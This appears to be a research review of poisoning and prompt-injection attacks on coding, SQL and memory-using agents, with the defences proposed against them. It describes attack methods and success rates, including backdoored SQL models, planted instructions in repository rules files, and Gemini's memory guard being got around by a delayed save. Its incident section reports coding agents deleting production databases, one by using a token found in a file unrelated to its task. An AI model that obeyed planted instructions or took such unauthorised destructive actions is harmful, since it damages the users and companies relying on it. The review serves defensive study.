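Some coding tools retrieve existing functions similar to the one a developer wants and give them to the model as examples. In *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when one of those functions has a security flaw. Their collection held 12,053 functions whose flaws developers had fixed. For each request, they added the most similar function that still had its flaw, and the model received one retrieved example.

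| Model | Vulnerable code without poison | With one poisoned function |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18% | 34% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 29% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 25% | 44% |

According to the paper's abstract, a single poisoned example can compromise up to 48% of the generated code. However, 29% of CodeLlama's output was vulnerable without any poison, so the attack added 19 percentage points.

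That average understates the effect of a poisoned example, because the tool retrieved a vulnerable function for only 38% of requests. If the other requests were unaffected, a poisoned example raised the chance of vulnerable code by about 42 percentage points for GPT-4o and 50 for CodeLlama. A simpler retriever, which matches words instead of embeddings, picked a vulnerable function for about 5% of requests, and the rates of vulnerable code rose by only 3 to 6 points. Poisoned examples in 5% of requests are unlikely to account for all of that rise, so part of it is probably noise. A language model judged whether the code was vulnerable, with 77% to 81% accuracy.

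An attacker who cannot predict the requests needs far more poisoned code. Adding about 2,400 vulnerable functions, equal to 20% of the collection, raised CodeLlama's rate from 29% to 36%.

In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) assume an attacker who can guess what developers will ask for but knows nothing about their system. The attacker publishes flawed code and waits for someone to copy it into the collection of examples that a coding tool retrieves from. The researchers added 85 flawed functions, one per task, to 12,053 clean ones. The tool retrieved three examples per request, and the flawed function for that task was always among them.

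| Model | Action success | With a defence that adds security advice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 80% | 40% |
| Code Llama 13B | 93% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 80% | 60% |

These rates include any flaws that the models would have introduced without poisoning. Each test request also described the same function that the poisoned example implemented. A real attacker would have to guess what users will request, and so would probably succeed less often. Rewording the requests made little difference to the attack on Code Llama, which worked for 78 of 85 reworded requests, compared with 79 before.

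Both studies used models that are now old or small, so their results are weak evidence of how often a current frontier model would copy the flaw. They also measured only the code the models wrote, and an agent that ran this code immediately would not necessarily cause damage. For example, one of the flaws in *CodePoisonRAG* lets outsiders insert their own commands into a database query, but it causes no harm until someone sends hostile input.

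### Backdoors in models that write database queries

Text-to-SQL models turn a plain-English question into a database query. In many products the query runs immediately, and the user may not be able to read SQL. *On the Security Vulnerabilities of Text-to-SQL Models* (2022) warned that a supplier's staff could plant backdoors by adding a few questions paired with malicious queries to the training data. A later attack, *TrojanSQL*, succeeded up to 99% of the time on fine-tuned models and up to 89% on models that worked from prompts.

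Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your LLM-based Text-to-SQL Models Secure?*, describe the ToxicSQL attack. The attacker fine-tunes a model on poisoned data and publishes it for others to download, or poisons a dataset that someone else uses. An attack counted as successful only if the malicious query also ran in a test database. This is a stricter test than AgentPoison's, which did not require a working command.

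The training set had 7,000 examples. When 0.44% of them, or about 31, were poisoned, the attack succeeded on 79.41% of questions containing the trigger. The success rate was 61.33% with about 17 poisoned examples and 0% with about eight. One version of the attack added a second command to the query, which in the paper's illustration deletes a table. With 1% of the training set poisoned, this version succeeded on 70.7% of questions containing the trigger. In a company, the result would also depend on whether the database account could delete tables and whether the software accepted two commands at once.

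The attack that succeeded 79.41% of the time also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 61.51% to 56.29%, which made it less stealthy. With ten times as much poison, the attack succeeded 85.81% of the time and accuracy was 60.93%. It is unclear why the smaller dose reduced accuracy more.

Two SQL checking tools flagged none of the malicious queries. These tools mainly check style and syntax, which a malicious query can get right, so the result is little evidence of how well dedicated security software would detect such queries. Lin and colleagues recommend a filter that holds back suspicious queries for review.

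In ToxicSQL, as in AgentPoison, the trigger has to appear in the user's question. Some of ToxicSQL's triggers were ordinary enough for a user to type by accident, so the attacker might not need any control over the requests. The models were small, with 60 million to 8 billion parameters. A company that uses a large commercial model through its maker's service would not be exposed to a poisoned download.

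### Hostile content in repositories

Liu and colleagues put hostile instructions in the rules files that set how a code editor's agent works on a project, then asked the agent to rework the code. They tried 314 instructions with each combination of editor and model. The table shows how often the agent ran a matching command on one of the five test projects.

| Editor | Model | Action success |
|---|---|---|
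| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Across all five projects, Cursor with automatic model choice also ran the command in 83 of 100 tests of attacks meant to disrupt systems or destroy data. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, 89.6% of the successful attacks did everything the attacker intended. The models date from 2025, and both editors ran commands without asking the user.

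More recent work suggests that an agent's exposure depends heavily on what the user asks it to do. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted hostile scripts in copies of 20 real repositories and gave OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.4, four kinds of task. They counted an attack as successful if a planted secret reached a test server, so their success rates are end-to-end.

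| Task | End-to-end success |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

Each figure covers about 480 runs, so the differences are much too large to be due to chance, except perhaps between the two lowest. Codex tended to inspect the configuration when it installed a project, but when it ran tests, it treated the test files as something to execute and rarely warned the user.

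The user had asked the agent to run the tests. A developer who ran the same tests by hand without reading them would also have run the script, so this is partly an old software problem and partly a failure of the model. Adding security rules to the agent's instructions produced more warnings but no clear drop in successful attacks, often because the warning came after the script had run. The agents had full permissions, and the study did not test deletion.

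In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) changed only the files that specify what an agent should install. A package can run code during installation, with the developer's permissions. The agents usually caught obvious misspellings of package names but almost always missed packages from untrusted sources.

Whether the agents caught an attack depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. With one untrusted source, the same model caught the attack in 10 of 10 runs in one harness and 9 of 30 in another. With a different source, it caught the attack in none of 10 runs in the first harness and all 10 in the second. A hospital or company therefore can't infer an agent's safety from tests of its model in a different harness.

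Agents can also download skills, which are packages of instructions and examples, from public marketplaces that require no security review. Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) built 1,070 malicious skills in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*. Bagmar and Saraf report that these attacks succeeded 11.6% to 33.5% of the time, while explicit hostile instructions never worked against strong defences.

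### How well do current models resist injection?

Anthropic publishes some of the lowest attack success rates. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, cites Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5, in which prompt injection in coding succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The attacker adapted to the model and had 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, in September.

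The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5, released in July, had a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The security firm Gray Swan ran that test, which covers prompt injection in general. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own browser software. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI has said prompt injection may never be fully solved.

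Independent figures for OpenAI's and Google's models are much higher, though they come from different tests. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), standard injections succeeded in 23.3% of cases on Codex with GPT-5.4 and 16.7% on Claude Code with the older Sonnet 4.5. These percentages are consistent with seven and five successes in 30 cases, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Claude Code also completed only 36.7% of its assigned tasks under attack, compared with 70% for Codex, so it may have had fewer opportunities to go wrong.

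The gap was wider when the attacker had changed the agent's instruction file, with the attack succeeding 63.3% of the time against Codex and 13.3% against Claude Code. In OpenClaw, the general assistant from the earlier memory tests, the same attack succeeded 86.7% of the time with both Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference between Sonnet's results in Claude Code and OpenClaw is further evidence that the harness matters at least as much as the model.

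A low rate per attempt can still add up. The table extends the earlier formula for 32 tries to n attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and sets p to Fable 5's figure of 0.41%. This assumes that the figure is the rate for a single attempt and that attempts are independent.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41% |
| 10 | 4.0% |
| 100 | 33.7% |
| 200 | 56.0% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% |

If 0.41% is instead the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded, the same formula gives about 0.002% per attempt. Anyone comparing models needs to know which of the two rates a developer has published.

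Treating attempts as independent is also a strong assumption. VentureBeat reports that, without safeguards, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one in 200 would almost certainly have succeeded. Some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others, so repeating an attack helped less than the formula predicts. In a coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

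Many people's agents may also read the same poisoned page. If each agent has a 0.41% chance of obeying it, about four in 1,000 would do so on average, whether or not their failures are independent.

Injection tests do not cover every risk in a hostile repository. A model that ignores every planted instruction could still run a malicious test file when its user asks it to run the tests.

### What carries over from EHRAgent

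Code models copied flaws from retrieved functions much as EHRAgent copied programs from its memory. One well-matched function was enough for the attack to work, even in a collection of more than 12,000.

Competition from genuine records also seems to weaken attacks on coding agents, as genuine cases about the targeted patient weakened MINJA on EHRAgent. Lin and colleagues' code collection included the repaired version of each function. The model's input had room for only one item from the collection, and the repaired version was usually chosen over the vulnerable one.

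Rephrasing the request weakened AgentPoison on EHRAgent, but it is less likely to help here because the poisoned functions in *CodePoisonRAG* matched the request's meaning and had no trigger to remove.

Attacks through repository files do not depend on a small memory or copied demonstrations. An agent typically reads a project's instruction file whatever the user asks, so the file does not have to outrank thousands of harmless ones. Database size may not matter much either. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) tested data leaks from database agents. A successful attack on GPT-4.1-mini took an average of six, four and six queries at three increasing database sizes. A less explicit attack took seven, seven and nine.

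A shared repository resembles the shared memory that MINJA exploited, since one person's contribution can affect everyone else's agent. But EHRAgent stored new cases without review, whereas many software projects require someone to approve each change, and version control records who made it and lets the team reverse it. These safeguards protect the repository, but they cannot undo the damage if an agent has already leaked a password or deleted a production database.

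## Which of these failures have happened outside the laboratory?

Coding agents have deleted live databases by accident. Companies have tried to plant advertising in the memories of commercial AI assistants. An intruder got malicious code into a release of Amazon's coding assistant, but a programming error stopped the malicious code from working. Poisoned data did not lead an agent to destroy records in any of the cases below.

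### The attack on Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant that programmers can install as an extension to the editor Visual Studio Code. In *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the cloud company AWS reports that an intruder added malicious code to the extension's public GitHub repository in July 2025. The intruder used an access token, a kind of password for software, held by the automated system that builds the extension. The token had broader permissions than it needed. Version 1.84.0 of the extension automatically included the malicious code.

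The code ran when a user opened the editor with the extension installed. According to releasealert.dev's vulnerability record *CVE-2025-8217*, it was supposed to call Q Developer's command-line tool, which would have made Amazon's own agent carry out the intruder's instructions. The security company Nudge Security describes the planted commands as a theoretical threat to users' files and cloud resources.

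The attack failed because a syntax error in the malicious code stopped the call to the agent, so the incident gives no evidence of whether the model would have followed the attacker's instructions. AWS concluded that the code had changed nothing in its services or its customers' systems.

In its first bulletin, on 23 July, AWS wrote only that someone had "attempted" an unapproved change and that end users were unaffected. In an update two days later, it acknowledged that the malicious code had gone out with the extension. Amazon replaced the credentials, removed the code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released a clean version. It also told customers to remove the old version, including any modified copies.

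This was a real attack on a widely available product, but it differs from the poisoning in the experiments. The agent would have received the instruction directly from a program rather than from its memory or a document, so a filter on retrieved records would not have inspected it.

### Hostile commands on public websites

Google found several websites with commands meant to make a visitor's AI assistant delete all the files on the visitor's machine. It also found a small number of attempts to steal data. Most were crude, and one was apparently an experiment by the site's owner. Google saw few signs of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025, and infers that attackers have not yet adopted them on a large scale.

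Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports similar findings from the security company Forcepoint. Some of the hidden instructions were pranks or harmless requests, such as asking an assistant to change its tone. The hostile ones were real attempts at indirect prompt injection, but finding a command on a page does not show that any agent obeyed it.

### Two demonstrations of memory poisoning

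Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes an attack on Google's assistant that drew press coverage in February 2025. The researcher demonstrated it on the commercial product using a personal subscription, so there was no outside victim. Gemini normally avoided saving memories while it processed untrusted text. An instruction hidden in a document got around this by delaying the save until the user sent an ordinary reply. Dash and colleagues later included this method in their benchmark as conditional command insertion.

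Gemini saved several invented facts about the researcher and repeated a false age when asked. It displayed a notice when it saved a memory, with a link to the saved list, so an attentive user could have caught the change. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact of such attacks as low. The impact rating seems reasonable for a false age, but it would be hard to defend if Gemini had stored a false drug allergy.

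In October 2025, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, demonstrated an attack on a chatbot it had built with Amazon Bedrock Agents. The chatbot booked trips, read web pages and saved a summary of each session to use in later ones. When a user asked it to read a malicious page, an instruction from the page ended up in the summary. In a later session, the chatbot booked a trip as requested and silently sent the booking details to the attacker's server.

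Each user had a separate memory, which confined the damage to one person but did not prevent the attack. Developers can keep these memories for up to 365 days, so a planted instruction could outlast the page it came from.

Unit 42 had left Amazon's optional filter, Bedrock Guardrails, switched off. Amazon says the filter provides effective protection, and Unit 42 agrees that Amazon's built-in protections can stop this attack, but reports no results from a test with them on. The demonstration therefore applies to a chatbot with minimal protection, and a success rate can't be estimated from one successful run.

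### Real use: companies advertising through assistants' memories

Microsoft (2026) reports memory poisoning by ordinary businesses. Over 60 days, its security researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts meant to plant promotional content in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies, including a security vendor, in fields that included health, finance and legal services.

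The companies hid the prompts behind links and buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. A click opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in. The request included an instruction to remember the company, for example as a trusted source, as well as to summarise the page. The most aggressive versions added whole passages of marketing copy. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools that let website owners add such buttons easily.

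An assistant that distrusts instructions on web pages might still accept the request as the user's own, because it appears in the box where the user normally types. The user clicked the button but agreed only to a summary.

Microsoft counted attempts but does not report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the content, or whether anyone received worse advice as a result. It says success varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in Copilot, its own assistant. It gives an invented example of a company that signs an expensive contract because of a poisoned recommendation. Microsoft also sells tools for detecting these links, so it has some interest in presenting the threat as serious.

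Even so, the report is good evidence that the motive and the means exist outside research. Several of the prompts promoted health-advice sites, and an assistant that had saved such a prompt might favour the site when a user later asked about symptoms or treatment. Microsoft adds that an assistant that treats a site as reliable may treat strangers' comments there the same way.

### PocketOS: a deleted database and missing backups

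PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings and customers. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one that its customers relied on. The company's founder gave an account about 30 hours later (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*), and an employee of Railway, which hosted the database, published another (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

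According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate set-up for testing. It ran into a mismatched credential and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. It then looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The agent deleted the production data with a single request, which took nine seconds and required no confirmation.

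When Crane later asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls the reply a confession, but a model generates such explanations after the event, and they may not identify the real cause. The rule on destructive actions that the agent quoted was also narrower than the coverage implies. It prohibited destructive commands in Git, a version-control system, and did not mention requests to a hosting company.

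The two first-hand accounts differ on the token and the backups.

| | Crane | Abdelwahab |
|---|---|---|
| The token | PocketOS created it to manage web domains and did not know it could delete data | It had account-wide access, the broadest kind |
| Narrower permissions | Railway did not offer them | Railway offered them, but did not make the choice obvious |
| Backups | They were in the same volume and disappeared with it | They looked unavailable to the customer, but Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters |
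| Recovery | The newest usable backup was three months old | Railway recovered the database, and the customer has all its data back |

The accounts differ in the last row because Crane wrote before PocketOS recovered its data. When Crane wrote, PocketOS had restored the three-month-old backup, and Crane had spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while drivers arrived to collect their cars. Tom's Hardware also reports the recovery.

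Press reports introduced further discrepancies. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the agent was allowed production-level access. The token did give it that access, but according to Crane, nobody had meant the agent to use it. Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026) dates the recovery to two days after the deletion, but wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor. Anthropic supplied only the model.

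Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface and now delays the deletion of backups too.

AgentPoison got an agent to produce a deletion command but did not establish whether a real system would carry one out. At PocketOS, an agent wrote a working deletion request and the hosting company's software accepted it. Nobody had poisoned that agent, so the two findings together make a deletion caused by poisoning plausible but do not show that one has occurred.

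### Claude Opus 5: a production database mistaken for a test one

Three months later, a newer model destroyed a live database without issuing an obvious deletion command. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the case to 28 July 2026. The most detailed report is Antipov's (2026) Russian-language article, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, whose title quotes the agent's message, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." Both sources rely on the developer's Reddit posts.

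The developer was reworking a personal website that compared tools. Claude Opus 5 was connected directly to the live database and had permission to run commands and repair the database's structure on its own. It used Prisma, a program that manages database structures, to compare two versions.

For this kind of comparison, Prisma needs a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds from a project's saved history of changes. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database, so Prisma emptied all 22 tables.

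The agent then began to rebuild the tables from an outdated history that did not include those for blog posts and access keys, so those two disappeared. The site lost almost 130 entries about tools, 21 comparison set-ups, its user accounts and its reviews. After a few minutes, the agent stopped to check for damage and told the developer what it had done.

Backups covered only part of the loss. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content, partly from information that survived elsewhere, but had to do unplanned work on the site. One report listed by the AI Incident Database dates the accident to early August, which cannot be right because Antipov's article appeared on 30 July.

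The command was mainly meant to compare, and one wrong address caused the deletion. Software that blocks only commands containing words such as "delete" would probably have let it through. A separate test database, or an account without permission to remove tables, would have prevented the loss.

### Other accidents, and what they have in common

TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports another case from September 2026, based on a Reddit post its writer later deleted. Claude Code allegedly removed 48,218 files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent mistook links for real folders and followed them into the developer's working files. The project's version history could not be recovered either, and other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup.

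Such accidents have happened before. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) describes one at a company using the coding tool Replit. The article was published on 23 July 2025, the same day as Amazon's bulletin about the attack on Q.

The published accounts of the PocketOS and Opus 5 cases describe ordinary mistakes with no planted content, so neither case is evidence of poisoning. In both, the agent could reach credentials that could destroy live data, and the customer's own backups were incomplete, out of date or gone. An attacker who deceived an agent in the same position could use the same permissions.

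The accidents also can't be used to estimate how often agents delete data. Nobody has counted how many agents work with similar permissions and cause no trouble, and developers are more likely to post about a destroyed database than about a session in which nothing went wrong.

A deletion caused by a poisoned record could look much like these accidents. To tell them apart, investigators would need to know which records and documents the agent had read beforehand, and the agent might leave these out of its explanation.

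### Has anyone poisoned a clinical agent?

A brief web search found no confirmed poisoning of a clinical agent in use, though it could have missed one. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) analyses how attackers might poison medical AI and states that all its scenarios are hypothetical.

In an interview published by Karolinska Institutet (2026), a Swedish medical university, researchers discuss a scenario in which a coordinated group attends many appointments with scripted medical histories. AI scribes, which turn conversations between doctors and patients into notes, write these histories into health records, and developers later train other systems on those records. The researchers call this "hypothetical threat modelling, not a documented incident".

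The closest case involving a real clinical product comes from the security company HiddenLayer. One of its researchers noticed a doctor using a widely deployed AI documentation assistant during a routine visit in 2025. HiddenLayer reports that its team worked out a complete attack within two hours that used hidden instructions as one step. This is a vendor's account of a possible attack, and it does not show that anyone attacked a clinic.

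The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none has happened. The researchers interviewed by Karolinska Institutet expect detection to be slow, especially where privacy rules limit what investigators can see.

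## Can poisoned memories be recognised or traced to their source?

A hospital can try to catch a poisoned memory by comparing its content with other memories, but this works only while most of the retrieved memories are genuine. It can also record where each memory came from and limit what memories from untrusted sources can make the agent do. This second method does not depend on most memories being genuine, but it needs correct source labels. The published designs also protect actions such as deletions better than they protect answers.

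To test both approaches, suppose an agent's memory contains a false note saying that patient A's data has moved to patient B's record. The note contains no instruction, but it does harm once the agent relies on it and reads the wrong record.

### Comparing related memories

In *A-MemGuard* (2025), Wei, Yang and colleagues check each memory against the others that the agent retrieved for the same question. Say a doctor asks when patient A last received a certain drug, and the agent retrieves the false note and three genuine cases about patient A. The defence then takes six steps:

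1. The agent's model considers each memory separately and explains how it would answer the question with that memory.
2. The model reduces each explanation to a short chain of steps. Three chains look up patient A, and one looks up patient B.
3. A judge model reads all four chains and writes a consensus plan, which here is to look up patient A.
4. The judge compares each chain with the plan. The chain from the false note disagrees, so the software leaves that note out of the model's input.
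5. The software stores the rejected chain in a separate memory of "lessons".
6. Before the agent acts, the software searches the lessons for chains that resemble the agent's new plan. If it finds any, the model has to reconsider the plan.

The judge checks whether one memory leads to a different result from the rest, so it does not need information about whether patient A's data has moved. An auditor that reads each record separately cannot make this comparison. In the tests on EHRAgent, a model used in this way left the attack's end-to-end success rate at 100% in three of four set-ups.

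### A-MemGuard's results on EHRAgent

Wei and colleagues attacked EHRAgent with AgentPoison. The table gives each rate without and then with A-MemGuard.

| Model | Embedding model | Retrieval | End-to-end | Accuracy on normal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | DPR | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 36.2% | 83.0% → 71.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | REALM | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 12.8% | 76.6% → 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPR | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 36.2% | 62.5% → 63.8% |
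| Llama 3.1 8B | REALM | 100% → 0% | 100% → 6.4% | 48.9% → 39.2% |

The abstract of *A-MemGuard* on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, reports that the defence cuts attack success by over 95%. On EHRAgent, attack success at the retrieval stage fell by that much, but the end-to-end rate fell by 64% to 94% and still averaged 23% with the defence on.

The gap between the two rates is hard to explain. The attack percentages fit a test of 47 requests. In each DPR set-up, poisoned retrieval succeeded for one request, yet 17 requests ended in the attacker's outcome. Under AgentPoison's definition, a retrieval rate of 100% would mean that every retrieved record was poisoned, leaving the defence no majority of genuine records to use. The researchers therefore probably counted a retrieval as poisoned if it included any poisoned record. If so, the cause of the other 16 outcomes is unclear.

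Wei and colleagues describe the loss in normal performance as minimal. Accuracy fell by about 12 points in one set-up and 10 in another, and barely changed in the rest. The test used too few requests to show whether even the larger drops were real or due to chance.

A-MemGuard worked better when the agent retrieved more memories. With Llama and DPR, the end-to-end attack success rate was 42.1% with two retrieved memories and 4.3% with eight. But extra memories help A-MemGuard only if most of them are genuine, and in Sunil and colleagues' tests, retrieving more memories made the MINJA attack stronger.

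Wei and colleagues also tested A-MemGuard against MINJA, but on a multiple-choice agent rather than EHRAgent. The attack success rate fell from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama.

The extra reasoning roughly doubled the text the models processed on EHRAgent, from about 3,600 tokens to 7,800. Chu puts A-MemGuard's overhead at about 15%, which is hard to reconcile with these counts, and credits it to different researchers.

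### When most of the retrieved memories are false

If the agent retrieves three false notes and one genuine case, the consensus plan is to look up patient B. The software then drops the genuine case and stores the correct reasoning as a mistake to avoid, so the agent may later reject a correct plan because it resembles that reasoning.

An attacker needs false records to outnumber genuine ones only among the closest matches. Thousands of genuine cases elsewhere in the memory give no protection if three of the four closest matches are false, which is why MINJA's records concern one chosen patient. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard works against a few false records but fails once an attacker has stored enough consistent ones to form the consensus.

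A group of false records may still leave other traces. Deshmukh and Das argue in *MemShield* that coordinated attacks show up in metadata, the information stored alongside a record's content. An example would be a burst of similar notes from one account.

Agreement between memories can also be misleading when there is no attacker. Hospitals sometimes merge duplicate records, and the first accurate note about a merger would disagree with every older case. A-MemGuard would tend to reject that note, even though it was the only up-to-date memory.

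### Combining answers with a guarantee

Some retrieval methods come with a mathematical guarantee against a limited number of malicious texts. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), Xiang, Wu and colleagues split the retrieved passages into separate groups and have the model answer the question once per group. With six passages in groups of two, one malicious passage can corrupt only one of the three answers. In one version, software counts how many answers contain each keyword and keeps the common keywords. The model then writes a final answer from those keywords without seeing the passages again.

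Each answer can add only one to a keyword's count, so the researchers can calculate the worst an attacker could do, whatever the malicious passage contains and even if the attacker knows how the defence works. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, the method answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. It could guarantee a correct answer under attack for 38% of the questions. In most tests, the attacker controlled one passage out of ten.

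The guarantee holds only if the useful genuine passages outnumber the malicious ones. Harmless passages that don't help answer the question don't count. For a newly admitted patient, the memory might hold no genuine evidence of where the data is, so a single false note could be enough to mislead the agent.

Answering once per group is expensive. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, avoid this by comparing embeddings. Their method forms every possible group of n texts from the K it has retrieved, finds the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the groups, and builds the model's input from the group at the centre. If e of the K texts are poisoned, the guarantee requires

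C(K − e, n) > ½ · C(K, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. By default, the method retrieves eight texts and forms groups of three, which gives 56 groups. One poisoned text leaves 35 clean groups, which is a majority. Two leave only 20, so the guarantee fails even though genuine texts outnumber poisoned ones by six to two.

This guarantee is also weaker, because it limits how far the poisoned texts can move the embedding of the combined text but does not ensure that the answer is right. In one test with 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, the attack succeeded 1% of the time and accuracy was 71%.

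Applying either method to EHRAgent would take extra work. Xiang and colleagues tested them on question answering and biography writing, and counting keywords is a poor way to combine four database programs. Software could instead run one program per retrieved case and compare the results, but this would require extra model calls.

### Using the source to rank memories

A filter that checks only the text of new memories has even less information than A-MemGuard. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), Karunanidhi poisoned the author's own memory software with ordinary false statements, such as a wrong number of playlists. These statements made up 1.2% of the memory. The software's filter rejected none of the 360 false statements, although it caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test. Accuracy on questions about past conversations fell from 85% to 30%.

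The software also ranked memories from web pages, tools and other agents lower, but at the default setting this made no detectable difference. An untrusted memory could overcome the penalty if its similarity to the question was 0.175 higher than a trusted memory's, and phrasing the false statements like the question raised their similarity by 0.32.

A larger penalty raised accuracy from 32% to 70% in a memory where most of the untrusted content was harmless. In another memory, where the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the penalty excluded all of those answers, and the agent answered only 5 of 120 questions correctly. A hospital would have this problem if its agent treated referral letters and outside laboratory results as untrusted. Karunanidhi proposes reserving a limited number of places for untrusted memories instead, but has not built such a system.

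### MemLineage: recording what shaped each memory

MemLineage, which Ouyang and Hou (2026) describe in *Memlineage*, lets an agent use untrusted memories for ordinary answers but not to justify sensitive actions, such as sending money. It depends on provenance, a record of where each memory came from and what it was derived from. The system has four main parts:

- *Signed entries* identify the writer. Each user, agent or tool has a secret key, and its signature shows who wrote a memory and whether anyone has changed it since.
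- A *tamper-evident log* stores a fingerprint of every entry. If someone alters an old entry, it no longer matches the log. Deleting a memory adds a notice to the log and leaves the original fingerprint in place.
- A *graph* links each new memory to the earlier ones that were in the model's input when the agent wrote it. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much the earlier memory influenced the new one.
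- A *propagation rule* carries distrust along those links.

Every memory has a level of distrust d, from 0 for trusted content to 3 for content from outside. A new memory takes the highest level among the earlier memories p whose weight w exceeds a threshold τ:

d(new) = max d(p), over all p with w(p) > τ

Suppose the false note about patient A came from a referral letter, so its level is 3. The agent writes a summary that draws on the note with a weight of 0.9 and on a genuine level 0 case with a weight of 0.8. If the threshold is 0.3, both links count, and the summary's level is also 3. Anything the agent later derives from the summary inherits that level, and a separate check blocks sensitive actions based on it.

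The rule fails when a weight is wrong. If the note's weight were 0.2, the rule would ignore it and treat the summary as trusted. A long chain of rewriting can have this effect. In one scripted series, the weight started at 0.9 and fell by 30% with each rewriting, so the fifth link had a weight of

0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22

That is below the 0.3 threshold, so the memory became trusted again. The rule also treats a memory as trusted if the software never recorded that the agent had read the note.

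The main tests used a simpler setting that gives everything in the model's input a weight of 1. An attacker can't dilute these weights, but the setting marks more memories as untrusted. Ouyang and Hou also describe stricter rules for memories with no recorded source. By their analysis, these rules would block a legitimate action based on a note the user had entered directly.

### How rewriting hides the source

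Agents usually store summaries, and a summary can leave out that its content came from a stranger. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a procedure on a web page and saves it as the user's usual procedure. The original wording may be gone, but the memory now looks more trustworthy than the page did.

The test used six small open-weight models in scenarios adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Depending on the model, 95.8% to 100% of the resulting memories presented outside content as something like the user's history or an approved procedure. The prompts did not require the models to keep track of sources, so better instructions might lower the rate. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the attack led to an unauthorised action in 49% of cases, and a prompt-injection filter made no difference.

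Xu and colleagues propose storing the source outside the text, where the model can't rewrite it. A claim in a summary then has no more authority than the least trusted source behind it. In their tests, no unauthorised high-risk action got through, provided that the labels for sources, user confirmations and risk were correct.

*Compaction Laundering* (2026) describes the same loss when coding agents shorten a long session. It notes that 2026 guidance from OWASP, a software-security organisation, already recommends attaching provenance to every memory write.

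### Tying authority to origin

In June 2026, Louck argued in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* that links between memories are not a safe basis for trust either. Rewriting can break a link, a trusted tool can repeat an attacker's text, and several false memories can look like independent confirmation.

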